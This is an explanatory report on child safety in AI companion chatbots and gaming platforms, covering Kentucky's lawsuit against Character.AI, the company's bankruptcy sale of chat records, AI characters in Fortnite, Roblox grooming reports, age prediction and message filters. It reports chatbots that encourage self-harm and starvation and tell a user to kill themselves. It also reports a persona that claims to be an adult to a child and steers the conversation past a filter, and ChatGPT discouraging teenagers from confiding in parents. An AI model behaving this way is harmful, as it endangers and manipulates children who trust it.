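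Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and said the documents also showed that Zuckerberg wanted sexually explicit chatbots kept away from younger users. The messages are good evidence that staff raised the risk inside the company, because they contain the warnings. They are weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided and why, because the employee was passing on what managers had said.

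### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 8 January, names Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied goodbye messages). The state redacted many specific allegations in the public copy, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026.

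Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which other states cite account figures from Kentucky's complaint. According to that notice, Character.AI's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten, had a declared age under 18.

This figure is the number of accounts opened since the service began in 2022, not the number of children using it at any one time. It may include several accounts opened by the same teenager and accounts that were soon abandoned. It also excludes minors who registered as adults. The states reasonably infer that there were many of them, because the company did not check ages adequately between 2022 and 2025, but this does not establish how many.

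The restored passages also quote chats. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2026) describes examples that the state dates to 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and encouraged them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, called them "just a kid" with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. Horwitz reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

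Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children, but the filing does not give every user's age. It is also unclear how the chats came about. If investigators produced some of them while posing as users, those chats have the same limits as other simulated-minor tests.

Kentucky cites a public interview from April 2023 as evidence that the founders wilfully disregarded foreseeable harm. In it, Shazeer explained why Google had not released LaMDA, a chatbot model he had worked on there. He said large companies have concerns about launching products "that can say anything", and that he wanted to launch his own product "as fast as we can".

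The complaint goes further, asserting that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". The interview passage it quotes is milder. Shazeer guesses that Google weighed the risk against what it stood to gain, and he does not mention children. Kentucky makes several of its claims about the founders' knowledge "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes a claim is true but does not claim to know it first-hand.

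| What the state quotes or cites | What the state infers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Company records of 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 | Many more minors registered as adults | How many individual children used the app, and how much |
| Chats from 2025 that encouraged self-harm and starvation | The product is defective and unreasonably dangerous | Who the users were and how common such replies were |
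| An email to the help centre in March 2025 | The company lacked effective safety measures | Who read the email and what they did about it |
| Shazeer's public remarks about launching quickly | The founders wilfully disregarded foreseeable harm | Whether they had considered the risk to children |

The complaint also quotes a letter from Disney demanding that Character.AI remove Disney characters. Disney wrote that some of the chatbots were "known, in some cases, to be sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children. Disney had its own interest in protecting valuable characters, but whether or not its accusation was accurate, the letter informed Character.AI of the alleged problem.

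### What a company's own records can prove

Internal rules and messages are good evidence because employees usually write them for colleagues who need to act on them, and have little reason to make their employer look worse than it is. Rules are especially strong evidence of what a company allows. Meta's document would prove this even if none of its chatbots had ever flirted with a child.

Knowledge is harder to prove, because a warning must have come before the harm and reached someone who could act on it. The email to Character.AI's help centre arrived more than a year after Sewell Setzer's death, so it is not evidence of what the company knew while he was using the app. It is relevant to what the company knew in the eight months between the email and the end of open-ended chat for minors.

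These records do not show how many children were harmed. Meta's rules contain no data on how often its chatbots flirted with children, and emails to a help centre come only from users who chose to complain. The 2.1 million figure counts accounts that might have been affected. The chats Kentucky quotes are compatible with one in 1,000 of those accounts having received similar replies, which would be about 2,100 accounts, or with one in ten, which would be about 210,000.

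Lawyers select which company documents to present, as they do with chat messages, so comparing companies by their documents is particularly risky. A company that studies the dangers of its product will produce more alarming memos than one that doesn't, even if its product is safer. Punishing companies for what these memos contain could also discourage employees from writing down their concerns.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and enforce age limits. The FTC also asked how they approve characters and make money from users' engagement. The answers could reveal whether a company trains its chatbots to keep children online.

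The FTC opened the inquiry under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The orders are therefore not findings against the companies. The companies' answers do not automatically become public, but the FTC can publish a report based on them.

State lawsuits may make more company records public. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and so did Texas. Attorneys general can often demand a company's documents before they sue, whereas families generally have to sue first. OpenAI's software scored Adam Raine's messages for signs of self-harm, so the company may well have similar scores for other young users. Those scores would be much better evidence of the scale of the problem than more excerpts from shocking chats, though they would measure distress rather than harm caused by ChatGPT.

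### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky filed its unredacted complaint. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News. In its application, the company cited high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits. It is unclear from these explanations how much of the trouble came from cases about children and how much from the expense of running chatbots for millions of people.

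Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, a year after calling some of the company's chatbots dangerous to children. Character.AI can still sell the same technology to others. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to a services agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, so Disney had been preparing before the bankruptcy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Disney also plans to hire most of Character.AI's staff.

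Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states had been investigating the company since the 2024 lawsuit over Setzer's death. They had tried to negotiate a solution but did not reach an agreement before the bankruptcy.

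The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists some of the states' accusations. Chatbots allegedly posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised conduct and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. The accusations closely resemble what campaign groups found when they posed as children, but are only partly independent confirmation because the states' notice also cites outside tests, including Common Sense Media's.

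The states wanted any buyer of Character.AI to check ages by more than a declared birthdate, restrict open-ended chat for minors, provide safeguards for users in crisis and remove characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers. They also wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale, and the buyer to train models on users' chats only as far as the users or their parents had validly agreed. The states pointed out that Character.AI had restricted minors' chats voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse the change.

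Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that Character.ai's 48-page standard contract for bidders included none of the states' nine conditions on user data. The court could still impose conditions when it approved a sale.

### The sale of the chat records

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for its app, brand and user data. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found nothing in the proposed agreement that required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limited how it could use the data. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge accepted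 the bid on condition that the backer be named. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the records for sale included sexual conversations with children and chats about suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address. The coalition also warned that the buyer could resell the records. Duncan (2026) adds in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the states had objected separately to Disney's licence.

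Users could still be identified from these records if their names were removed. The states argue that a long chat history may contain enough about someone's job, home and location to identify them. A teenager who has told a persona about their school, their town and a quarrel with a named friend would be at least as easy to identify.

The two sides may also disagree about what the company promised. Illinois says Character.AI told consumers it would not sell their personal information. Bot Mutiny notes that a bankruptcy-law safeguard the states rely on applies only if a company promised not to transfer users' data, and reports that Character.AI's policy contains no such promise. Both accounts could be accurate. A company can promise not to sell data in the ordinary course of business but reserve the right to transfer it with the business itself, a distinction few 14-year-olds would have understood.

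The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. These scores could show how many users the company believed were in danger, and when, but they would be much less informative if they measured the likelihood of breaking the rules rather than danger to the user. The states complained that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures that the court did not have, so potential investors may know more about the app's record than the parents of children who used it.

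The company announced the results of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, over three times its opening cash offer. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence and some of the company's legal claims for $20 million. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, will get the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

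Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or associated data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer so that those users can continue as before. Excluding minors' data is a major concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. The chats of a 13-year-old who registered as an adult could still go to the buyer, and by the states' account there are probably many such children.

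The company's promise covers "accounts of under-18 users", which leaves out chats that users wrote as minors if they have since turned 18. Someone who confided in a persona at 15 in 2023, for example, is now an adult. The states had asked the court to protect chats from users' childhoods as well.

The announcement does not mention what will happen to the minors' records that are not transferred. Deleting these records would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence of how the chatbots treated them, including evidence relevant to Kentucky's case. The court could order the company to keep a sealed copy for investigators and bar any commercial use. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

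## AI characters and human predators on gaming platforms

Police and regulators have dealt for years with adults who approach children on gaming platforms. Game characters that can hold a conversation are much newer, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, introduced its first prominent one in May 2025.

### How a talking game character works

An AI game character is a persona, like those in companion apps. In Fortnite, the player can speak to it aloud. *Epic Fortnite creators test AI conversations tool*, from AI Directory, explains that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite models handle the audio and write the reply, which ElevenLabs software turns into speech.

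GameRevolution's *Epic Games Adds Chat-Enabled AI NPCs To Fortnite* describes non-player characters (NPCs) that can respond to what the player says, trigger events in the game and retain details from the current session. If they forget everything afterwards, they have less to build a relationship on than a companion app that remembers what a child has confided over months. A child could still grow fond of them, as children do of characters with scripted lines.

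Google decides what its model should refuse, Epic adds its own safety systems and rules, the character's creator writes the persona, and parents can switch the feature off. Because responsibility is divided among them, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic added an AI version of the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader to *Fortnite* on 16 May 2025, using Gemini 2.0 and a re-creation of the late James Earl Jones's voice, according to VideoGamer's *Fortnite plans for more “AI-powered NPCs”* (2025). Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, announced that players under 13 would need a parent's permission to talk to him. In countries with a higher age of digital consent, that age applied.

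Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Fortnite's AI Darth Vader swore on his first day and that Epic rushed out a correction. Epic said the swearing "shouldn't happen again", according to Dark Horizons, which also repeats a list of other remarks Vader allegedly made that day, including threats and a comment about a female character's body.

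Few game characters are likely to get as much supervision as Vader did, since two large companies were responsible for that one persona and both had a valuable brand to protect. Swear words are among the easiest things for a filter to catch, so a filter that misses them may well miss a friendly message that asks a child to keep a secret. These reports describe Vader making crude remarks, but none describes the character grooming a child.

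The lawsuits described earlier over individual children concern companion apps and general-purpose assistants, not characters inside games. The absence of game characters from these cases is only weak evidence that they are safe, because children have had little time to interact with them and most investigators have focused on other products.

### Rules for characters that players create

In June 2025, Epic announced a tool that would let Fortnite's creators choose an AI character's voice, tone and personality (CGMagazine's *State of Unreal 2025* (2025)). Epic released the tool, called Conversations, as an experiment on 16 April 2026 (Insider Gaming's *Fortnite Adds AI-Powered NPCs as Creative Experimental Feature*). Creators could build characters but could not yet publish game worlds containing them, so ordinary players would not have met many.

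The same day, Epic Games added rules for these characters to its *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026). Creators may not make personas that role-play as romantic partners or are designed to give medical or mental health guidance, and they may not try to bypass Epic's safety systems. Epic's other rules for creators also apply.

Before the characters reached the public, Epic banned romance, which addresses the kind of persona that caused much of the trouble on companion apps. However, none of the three new rules mentions guilt appeals or secrecy, so a "best friend" character could beg a 10-year-old not to log off without breaking the romance ban. The mental health rule has a similar gap. It restricts a character's purpose but doesn't cover how the character should respond if a child mentions suicide, so a pirate character could simply stay in role, which would help the child no more than bad advice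 from a therapist persona.

Roblox and Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, also rely heavily on independent developers, who make most of Roblox's games and can add bots to Discord's group chats. If a developer connects a game or bot to a language model, the developer writes the persona, and Roblox or Discord may not know what it contains.

### The Senate investigation of Roblox

The record on human offenders is far larger than the record on AI characters. On 12 August 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin told Roblox that their subcommittee had opened an investigation. Their letter (Hawley and Durbin, 2026) cites news reports of arrests and lawsuits involving adults who allegedly met children on Roblox, then groomed, extorted, kidnapped or raped them. The senators asked Roblox what share of reported accounts a human had investigated, how it stops adults from posing as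 children, and why its new age checks do not apply to chat functions that developers build into their own games.

Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, replied that the platform is "built on the foundation of safety" and that the company looked forward to explaining how it protects children (Lang, 2026, *The U.S. Senate Is Investigating Roblox Over Child Safety*).

The subcommittee held a hearing on 17 November. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Roblox and Online Gaming* (2026) lists two survivors, a lawyer from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a law professor as witnesses, but nobody from Roblox. *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that they testified about how predators groom children on the platform, and that Roblox has used an arbitration clause to block lawsuits. Arbitration moves a dispute from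 a court to a private decision-maker, so evidence from these cases may never become public as Adam Raine's chats with ChatGPT did.

### What the count of 65,381 reports measures

Hawley and Durbin write that Roblox reported 65,381 instances of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025. They cite a table from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives such reports from companies and the public, so the figure counts the reports that Roblox itself submitted. Roblox (2025) says it submitted 24,522 reports in 2024, or 0.12% of all the reports NCMEC received. In 2025, it submitted about 0.3% of the 21.3 million reports.

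Roblox's reports rose by 167% in a year, but grooming may have risen by much less, or not at all. A law passed in 2024 requires companies to report online enticement, in which someone communicates with a child to commit a sexual offence or abduction. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says enticement reports from all sources rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and that the new law affected the increase. Roblox's rise is close to that figure, and Lang adds that better detection could also explain part of it.

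The count can also be too low. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told senators on NCMEC's behalf that US law requires companies to report the exploitation they know about but not to look for it. A platform that searches hard will therefore report more than a careless one with the same number of offenders, so Discord's nearly 490,000 reports in 2025 do not establish that it is more dangerous than Roblox.

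The number of reports also does not equal the number of children involved. Roblox (2026) acknowledges that some of its reports list several children's accounts, and several reports could concern the same child.

NCMEC has criticised the quality of the reports too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC calls Roblox a "primary location where suspects meet and recruit minors for abuse". NCMEC complained that Roblox's reports about chats did not identify the child victim. It also found that Roblox submitted far fewer reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children to harm themselves or others, than the public submitted about Roblox. Discord's reports about chats often lacked any location or account information for the people involved, so police could not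 act on them.

Roblox denied that its reports had significant quality problems. It pointed out that NCMEC had given it only the number of public reports about sadistic exploitation, without the account names it would need to investigate them. It added that an offender may use Roblox only to suggest moving to another service, which breaks Roblox's rules but would probably not be reportable. This is a fair but unsettling explanation of the low count, because it means Roblox's reports can leave out children whom offenders first met there. The company has since improved how it identifies victims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

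### How often offenders use AI to reach children

Child-protection organisations, including Terre des Hommes Netherlands, list grooming among the crimes that AI has helped people commit. An offender could use AI to write to a child or to sound like someone the child's age. The best official figures barely measure this use of AI in grooming.

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that linked generative AI to child sexual exploitation. Most of them came from one company checking its own data, so news stories could easily mislead readers by presenting the total as 1.5 million crimes against children.

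| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images in AI training data, reported by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that companies identified in training data | Over 12,000 |
| People possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse images | Over 182,000 |
| Other uses of AI, including exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how anyone used AI | Over 133,000 |

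Reports of offenders using AI in conversations with children would be in the group of just over 3,000, about 1% of all reports excluding Amazon's 1.1 million. That group covers several uses of AI, and "chat-based exploitation" might mean that an adult used AI to write to a child or that a user acted out abuse with a chatbot. Some cases may also be among the 133,000 reports with too little information. Offenders who use AI to write messages may leave no sign of it, so a platform could correctly report grooming without anyone learning that AI was involved.

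The available counts are therefore evidence that AI-assisted contact with children happens, but they do not establish how common it is. They are much stronger evidence that people use AI to make abuse images.

### Roblox's protections against grooming

Roblox's main protections are age checks meant to separate adults from children, filters that screen messages as players send them, and software that looks for users who behave like groomers.

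Roblox requires users of any age to pass a facial age check before they can chat. It scheduled this for Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in the first week of December 2025 and for other countries in January 2026, according to SBS's *Roblox to introduce age-guessing tech ahead of Australia's youth social media ban* (2025). Australian children aged 13 to 15 also lost voice chat with adults (eSafety, *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming*). In 2026, Roblox launched separate accounts for under-16s, called Roblox Kids and Roblox Select. It introduced them first in countries including Australia (The Nightly, *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety*, 2026) and then worldwide (Dayanand, *Roblox rolls out new child accounts worldwide with tighter safety controls*).

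Age checks cannot stop every groomer. The Irish Examiner's *Cases of 'sadistic' online sexual exploitation of children surges globally, experts warn* reports that the people behind sadistic exploitation are often teenagers or young adults. Even a perfectly accurate check would let a 15-year-old offender talk to other 15-year-olds.

Text filters block messages that share personal information or try to move a conversation to another service, because offenders usually want to continue somewhere with less supervision. Grooming rarely shows in a single message, so Roblox also uses an AI system called Sentinel to detect potential groomers and has made it openly available to other platforms. Software of this kind can look for patterns in a user's messages, such as repeated questions to different children about their age and whether they are alone. It may also flag harmless messages, such as those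 from a kind older cousin, so a human has to review what it finds.

### What Australia's tests found

Australia offers the best public test of these protections. In 2025, Roblox made nine commitments to the country's regulator, eSafety, including private accounts for under-16s. Late that year, Roblox said it had met all nine, according to PC Gamer's *After its teen social media ban, Australia is swooping on Roblox*. eSafety then ran its own tests of the platform.

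The results, which eSafety published in August 2026, were poor. Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could reply to each other's posts on forums outside the games. Anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile and connections, and children could not hide their profile information. The tests did not measure how many adults had used these features to groom a child.

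Roblox maintains that it was complying with the law and had "delivered on the commitments we made", according to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). It still signed an undertaking that eSafety can enforce in court. Roblox agreed to stop adults from contacting children they do not know unless a parent consents, make children's accounts private by default, and tell users what happened to their complaints. It had three months to make the changes. The undertaking lasts three years (Sinha, 2026, *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia*).

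Roblox must also pay an independent auditor to assess its protections, including its age checks. It is the first company that eSafety has required to do this. The two sides' accounts suggest an audit is useful because Roblox could truthfully say it had introduced every feature it promised while adults still had ways to reach children that those features did not cover.

The British regulator, Ofcom, has also demanded protections that stop adults from contacting children they do not know, according to Roblox's published response. In October, eSafety warned that some major technology companies were still doing too little for children and threatened further penalties (The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026)).

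### The gap between English and Arabic

Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but still lacks effective tools for Arabic, according to *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026), an article in the UAE newspaper The National.

Even in English, the detection rate is only "up to" 98%, so at best one attempt in 50 gets through. If each attempt had the same independent 2% chance of getting through, an offender who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Roblox can punish users it catches, which should stop many of them well before 50 attempts.

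Roblox has turned chat off entirely in the Emirates. Ibrahim (2026), in *حسابات جديدة للأطفال تربط المحتوى والتواصل بالعمر الحقيقي*, reports that in June the company gave the newspaper Emarat Al Youm seven reasons for keeping some chat features off in most Middle Eastern markets: four technical, two about safety and one regulatory. This is a defensible choice for a company that cannot moderate a language well, but it also prevents children there from using the feature to talk to their friends. Arabic speakers in countries where chat remains on may also get weaker protection than English speakers in the same game.

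### Which lessons apply to AI characters

Looking for patterns across messages should work at least as well on AI characters as on people. A platform that runs its own character can keep both its instructions and its replies, and the character does not disguise its behavior to avoid detection. The platform could check whether a character repeatedly praises one child, asks for secrecy or objects when the child leaves. This is harder if an outside developer runs the character. Hawley and Durbin raised the same weakness about developers' chat functions. If a platform protects only the features it built, children remain exposed to both AI characters and human predators in the features developers built.

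The language gap also applies to AI characters. A model may chat with a child in fluent Arabic on a platform whose filters barely work in Arabic. Turning off chat between players would not necessarily turn off the characters.

Independent testing is even more useful for AI characters than for human users. Australia's testers could find ways for adults to reach children on Roblox, but they could not test every adult there. Testers posing as children could hold thousands of conversations with an AI character before any child used it, and repeat them after every update.

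Separating adults from children does not work against AI characters, because a character has no age beyond the one in its persona description. An age check can still keep a young child away from an unsuitable character. Filters that stop people from moving a child to another service would also do little, since an AI character can harm the child on the original platform.

Banning and prosecuting offenders has no direct equivalent for AI characters. This affects the statistics because NCMEC's definition of online enticement requires an individual who intends to commit an offence. If an AI game character started a sexual conversation with a child, there might be no such individual, and the case would not fit the category. Official reports could therefore show almost no grooming by AI characters even if it were common. NCMEC already receives reports from Character.AI, but more than half of those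 in 2025 lacked enough information to tell where the offence took place.

A company can correct a faulty character for every player at once, which no one can do with human offenders. But the character can talk to thousands of children at once, and the company has to learn about the fault first. Epic corrected Vader's swearing quickly after players posted many videos of him on social media, but a child whom a character has persuaded to keep a secret is unlikely to post a video of the conversation.

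## How platform safeguards work and how they perform

Most of a chatbot company's protections for minors apply only to accounts it believes belong to minors. Unless the company notices, a 13-year-old who registers as an adult gets the adult version of ChatGPT and can still chat freely with Character.AI's personas.

### Estimating a user's age

Age assurance can be as simple as asking for a birthdate, which a child can easily make up. An identity document is more reliable but reveals who the user is. Other systems estimate age from a face or from behaviour. Roblox scans the faces of users who want to chat, while OpenAI mainly looks at how people use ChatGPT.

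OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals its software uses, including the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Such software typically combines these signals into a score, and the company sets the score above which it treats someone as a minor. OpenAI moves flagged accounts to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult birthdate. An adult can undo this by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government document or, in some countries, both.

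Software that identifies minors can be fairly accurate and still make many mistakes. Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
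| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software misses 10,000 minors, and 45,000 of the 135,000 people it flags as minors are adults. It misjudges only one adult in 20, but a third of its flags are wrong because the service has nine times as many adults as minors. If only 5% of users were minors, more than half of the flags would be wrong.

The company could lower the score needed for a flag. If the software then caught 95% of minors but flagged 10% of adults, it would miss 5,000 minors instead of 10,000 and flag 90,000 adults instead of 45,000. For each additional minor it caught, it would wrongly flag nine more adults. That could still be worthwhile, since a wrongly flagged adult loses some features until they verify their age, while a 13-year-old whom the software misses gets no teenage protections. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company puts teenagers'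 safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict.

Checking everyone's age with a selfie or identity card would reduce both kinds of error, but all one million people in the example would have to submit one. With age prediction, at most the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults would have to, but software analyses the behaviour of all one million, including what they talk about. OpenAI lets eligible users opt out of age prediction only if they verify their age with Persona, using a selfie or identity card.

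OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a birthdate or estimated age. This limits what a data breach could expose, but it may not reassure someone who has discussed an illness or their sexuality with ChatGPT and doesn't want to prove who they are. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults wrongly placed in the teenage version had these privacy worries.

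The opposite error, treating minors as adults, also happens. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, where he works. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts that mentioned topics such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version. Even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, the accounts remained classified as adult.

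This is not a measured error rate, because the testers were adults using new accounts, and their hours and habits may not have looked like a teenager's to software that considers both. But the software doesn't need to estimate age from such patterns when a user says they are 13. A company could switch on the protections at once and let an adult who was joking reverse the change.

### Removing open-ended chat

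Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors in stages. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune. TechRadar reports that the company began closing the chats in the United States on 24 November 2025, then extended the ban to other countries. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling its measures "more conservative than our peers".

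The ban removes the free conversation in which grooming-like chat develops. In a Story, a child steers the plot by making choices, which leaves little opportunity for the child to confide in the character or for the character to ask for secrecy. Filters try to catch each harmful reply, whereas a product without free conversation produces far fewer. The child can still grow attached to a favourite character. eSafety also warns that young people may come across unsuitable content on the platform because anyone can create a chatbot there.

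Whether the ban works depends on how well Character.AI can identify minors. The company announced a new age-assurance system with the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but the plan immediately raised questions about verification. A year later, 40 attorneys general raised similar concerns in the company's bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General says they consider the restrictions incomplete and worry that they could be circumvented.

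They also object that the restrictions are voluntary. The ban was still in place when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but it is now selling the platform, subject to court approval. The company has said it will not transfer under-18 accounts, so a buyer will probably start with few users it knows to be minors. The buyer could later let teenagers sign up for open-ended chat again unless a law or court order prevents it.

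In September 2025, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or inappropriate romance with teenagers and directing them to expert resources instead, according to DRG News (2025). In January 2026, it went further and announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but keep its assistant available to them. Meta thus treated characters as the main danger, an approach that would not have helped Adam Raine, who became attached to an assistant.

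### Rules for how the model treats minors

Companies can also let teenagers keep chatting but change how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should act in a document called the Model Spec. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes some of its rules for under-18s. Under these rules, ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic.

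The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. It is not a separate app or model, so OpenAI can change the rules quickly without training a new model. But the underlying model has learned to talk to adults, and a few instructions have to restrain that behavior in every conversation.

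ChatGPT followed the rule against sexual role-play in the institute's tests. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026) reports that it also did not give testers instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But ChatGPT scored below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines.

The rules about feelings had much less effect, since ChatGPT still talked like a friend to testers who treated it like one. One likely reason is that a request for sexual role-play is easy to recognise, while friendliness turns into a simulated friendship gradually. A company has to draw a line somewhere between ordinary kindness, such as "That sounds hard", and promises like "I'm always here for you". Companies may also worry that a colder chatbot could lose users.

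*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on the lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October. Arizona's complaint alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. That may well be true, but it does not show that the protections work.

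### Filters on messages

A filter is a separate program that reads what the user or the chatbot writes and scores it for categories such as sexual content or self-harm. If the score is high enough, the company can block the message, replace it or show a helpline number.

On a teenager's ChatGPT account, the "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says the setting reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Covering romantic role-play is an improvement on filters that look only for explicit sex. None of these categories covers a chatbot that acts as a non-romantic "best friend" and asks for secrecy, so preventing that depends on the model's behaviour rules.

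Blocking one message does not end a harmful conversation. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test quoted in Character.AI's bankruptcy filings, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and a character claimed to be 21. After the filter blocked a message during a sexual exchange, the character suggested moving to a private chat, although the conversation was already private. The filter had detected the problem but let the conversation continue. Ending it and sending the character for review would have been safer.

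According to Giella, Character.AI introduced further measures in 2026, including stronger monitoring of conversations and mental health resources for users who express thoughts of self-harm. There is a little evidence of improvement. In October 2026, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* trying and failing to reproduce the replies that Kentucky says the app's chatbots gave in 2025.

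Oberoi does not say how many messages he sent, which characters he chose or what age his account gave. The number of messages matters because replies vary. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of every 100 replies to such messages, a reporter who sent 20 would have an 82% chance of seeing no such reply. His result makes it less likely that harmful replies are common, but they could still happen often enough to endanger some of the platform's many users. His result also does not cast doubt on Kentucky's examples, which predate the new measures.

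### Crisis referral

When a teenager mentions suicide or self-harm, most chatbots are supposed to suggest a hotline, a professional or a trusted adult, but they first have to recognise the crisis. Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions and respond appropriately. A teenager with depression who never uses the word "suicide" may therefore get study tips rather than a suggestion to seek help.

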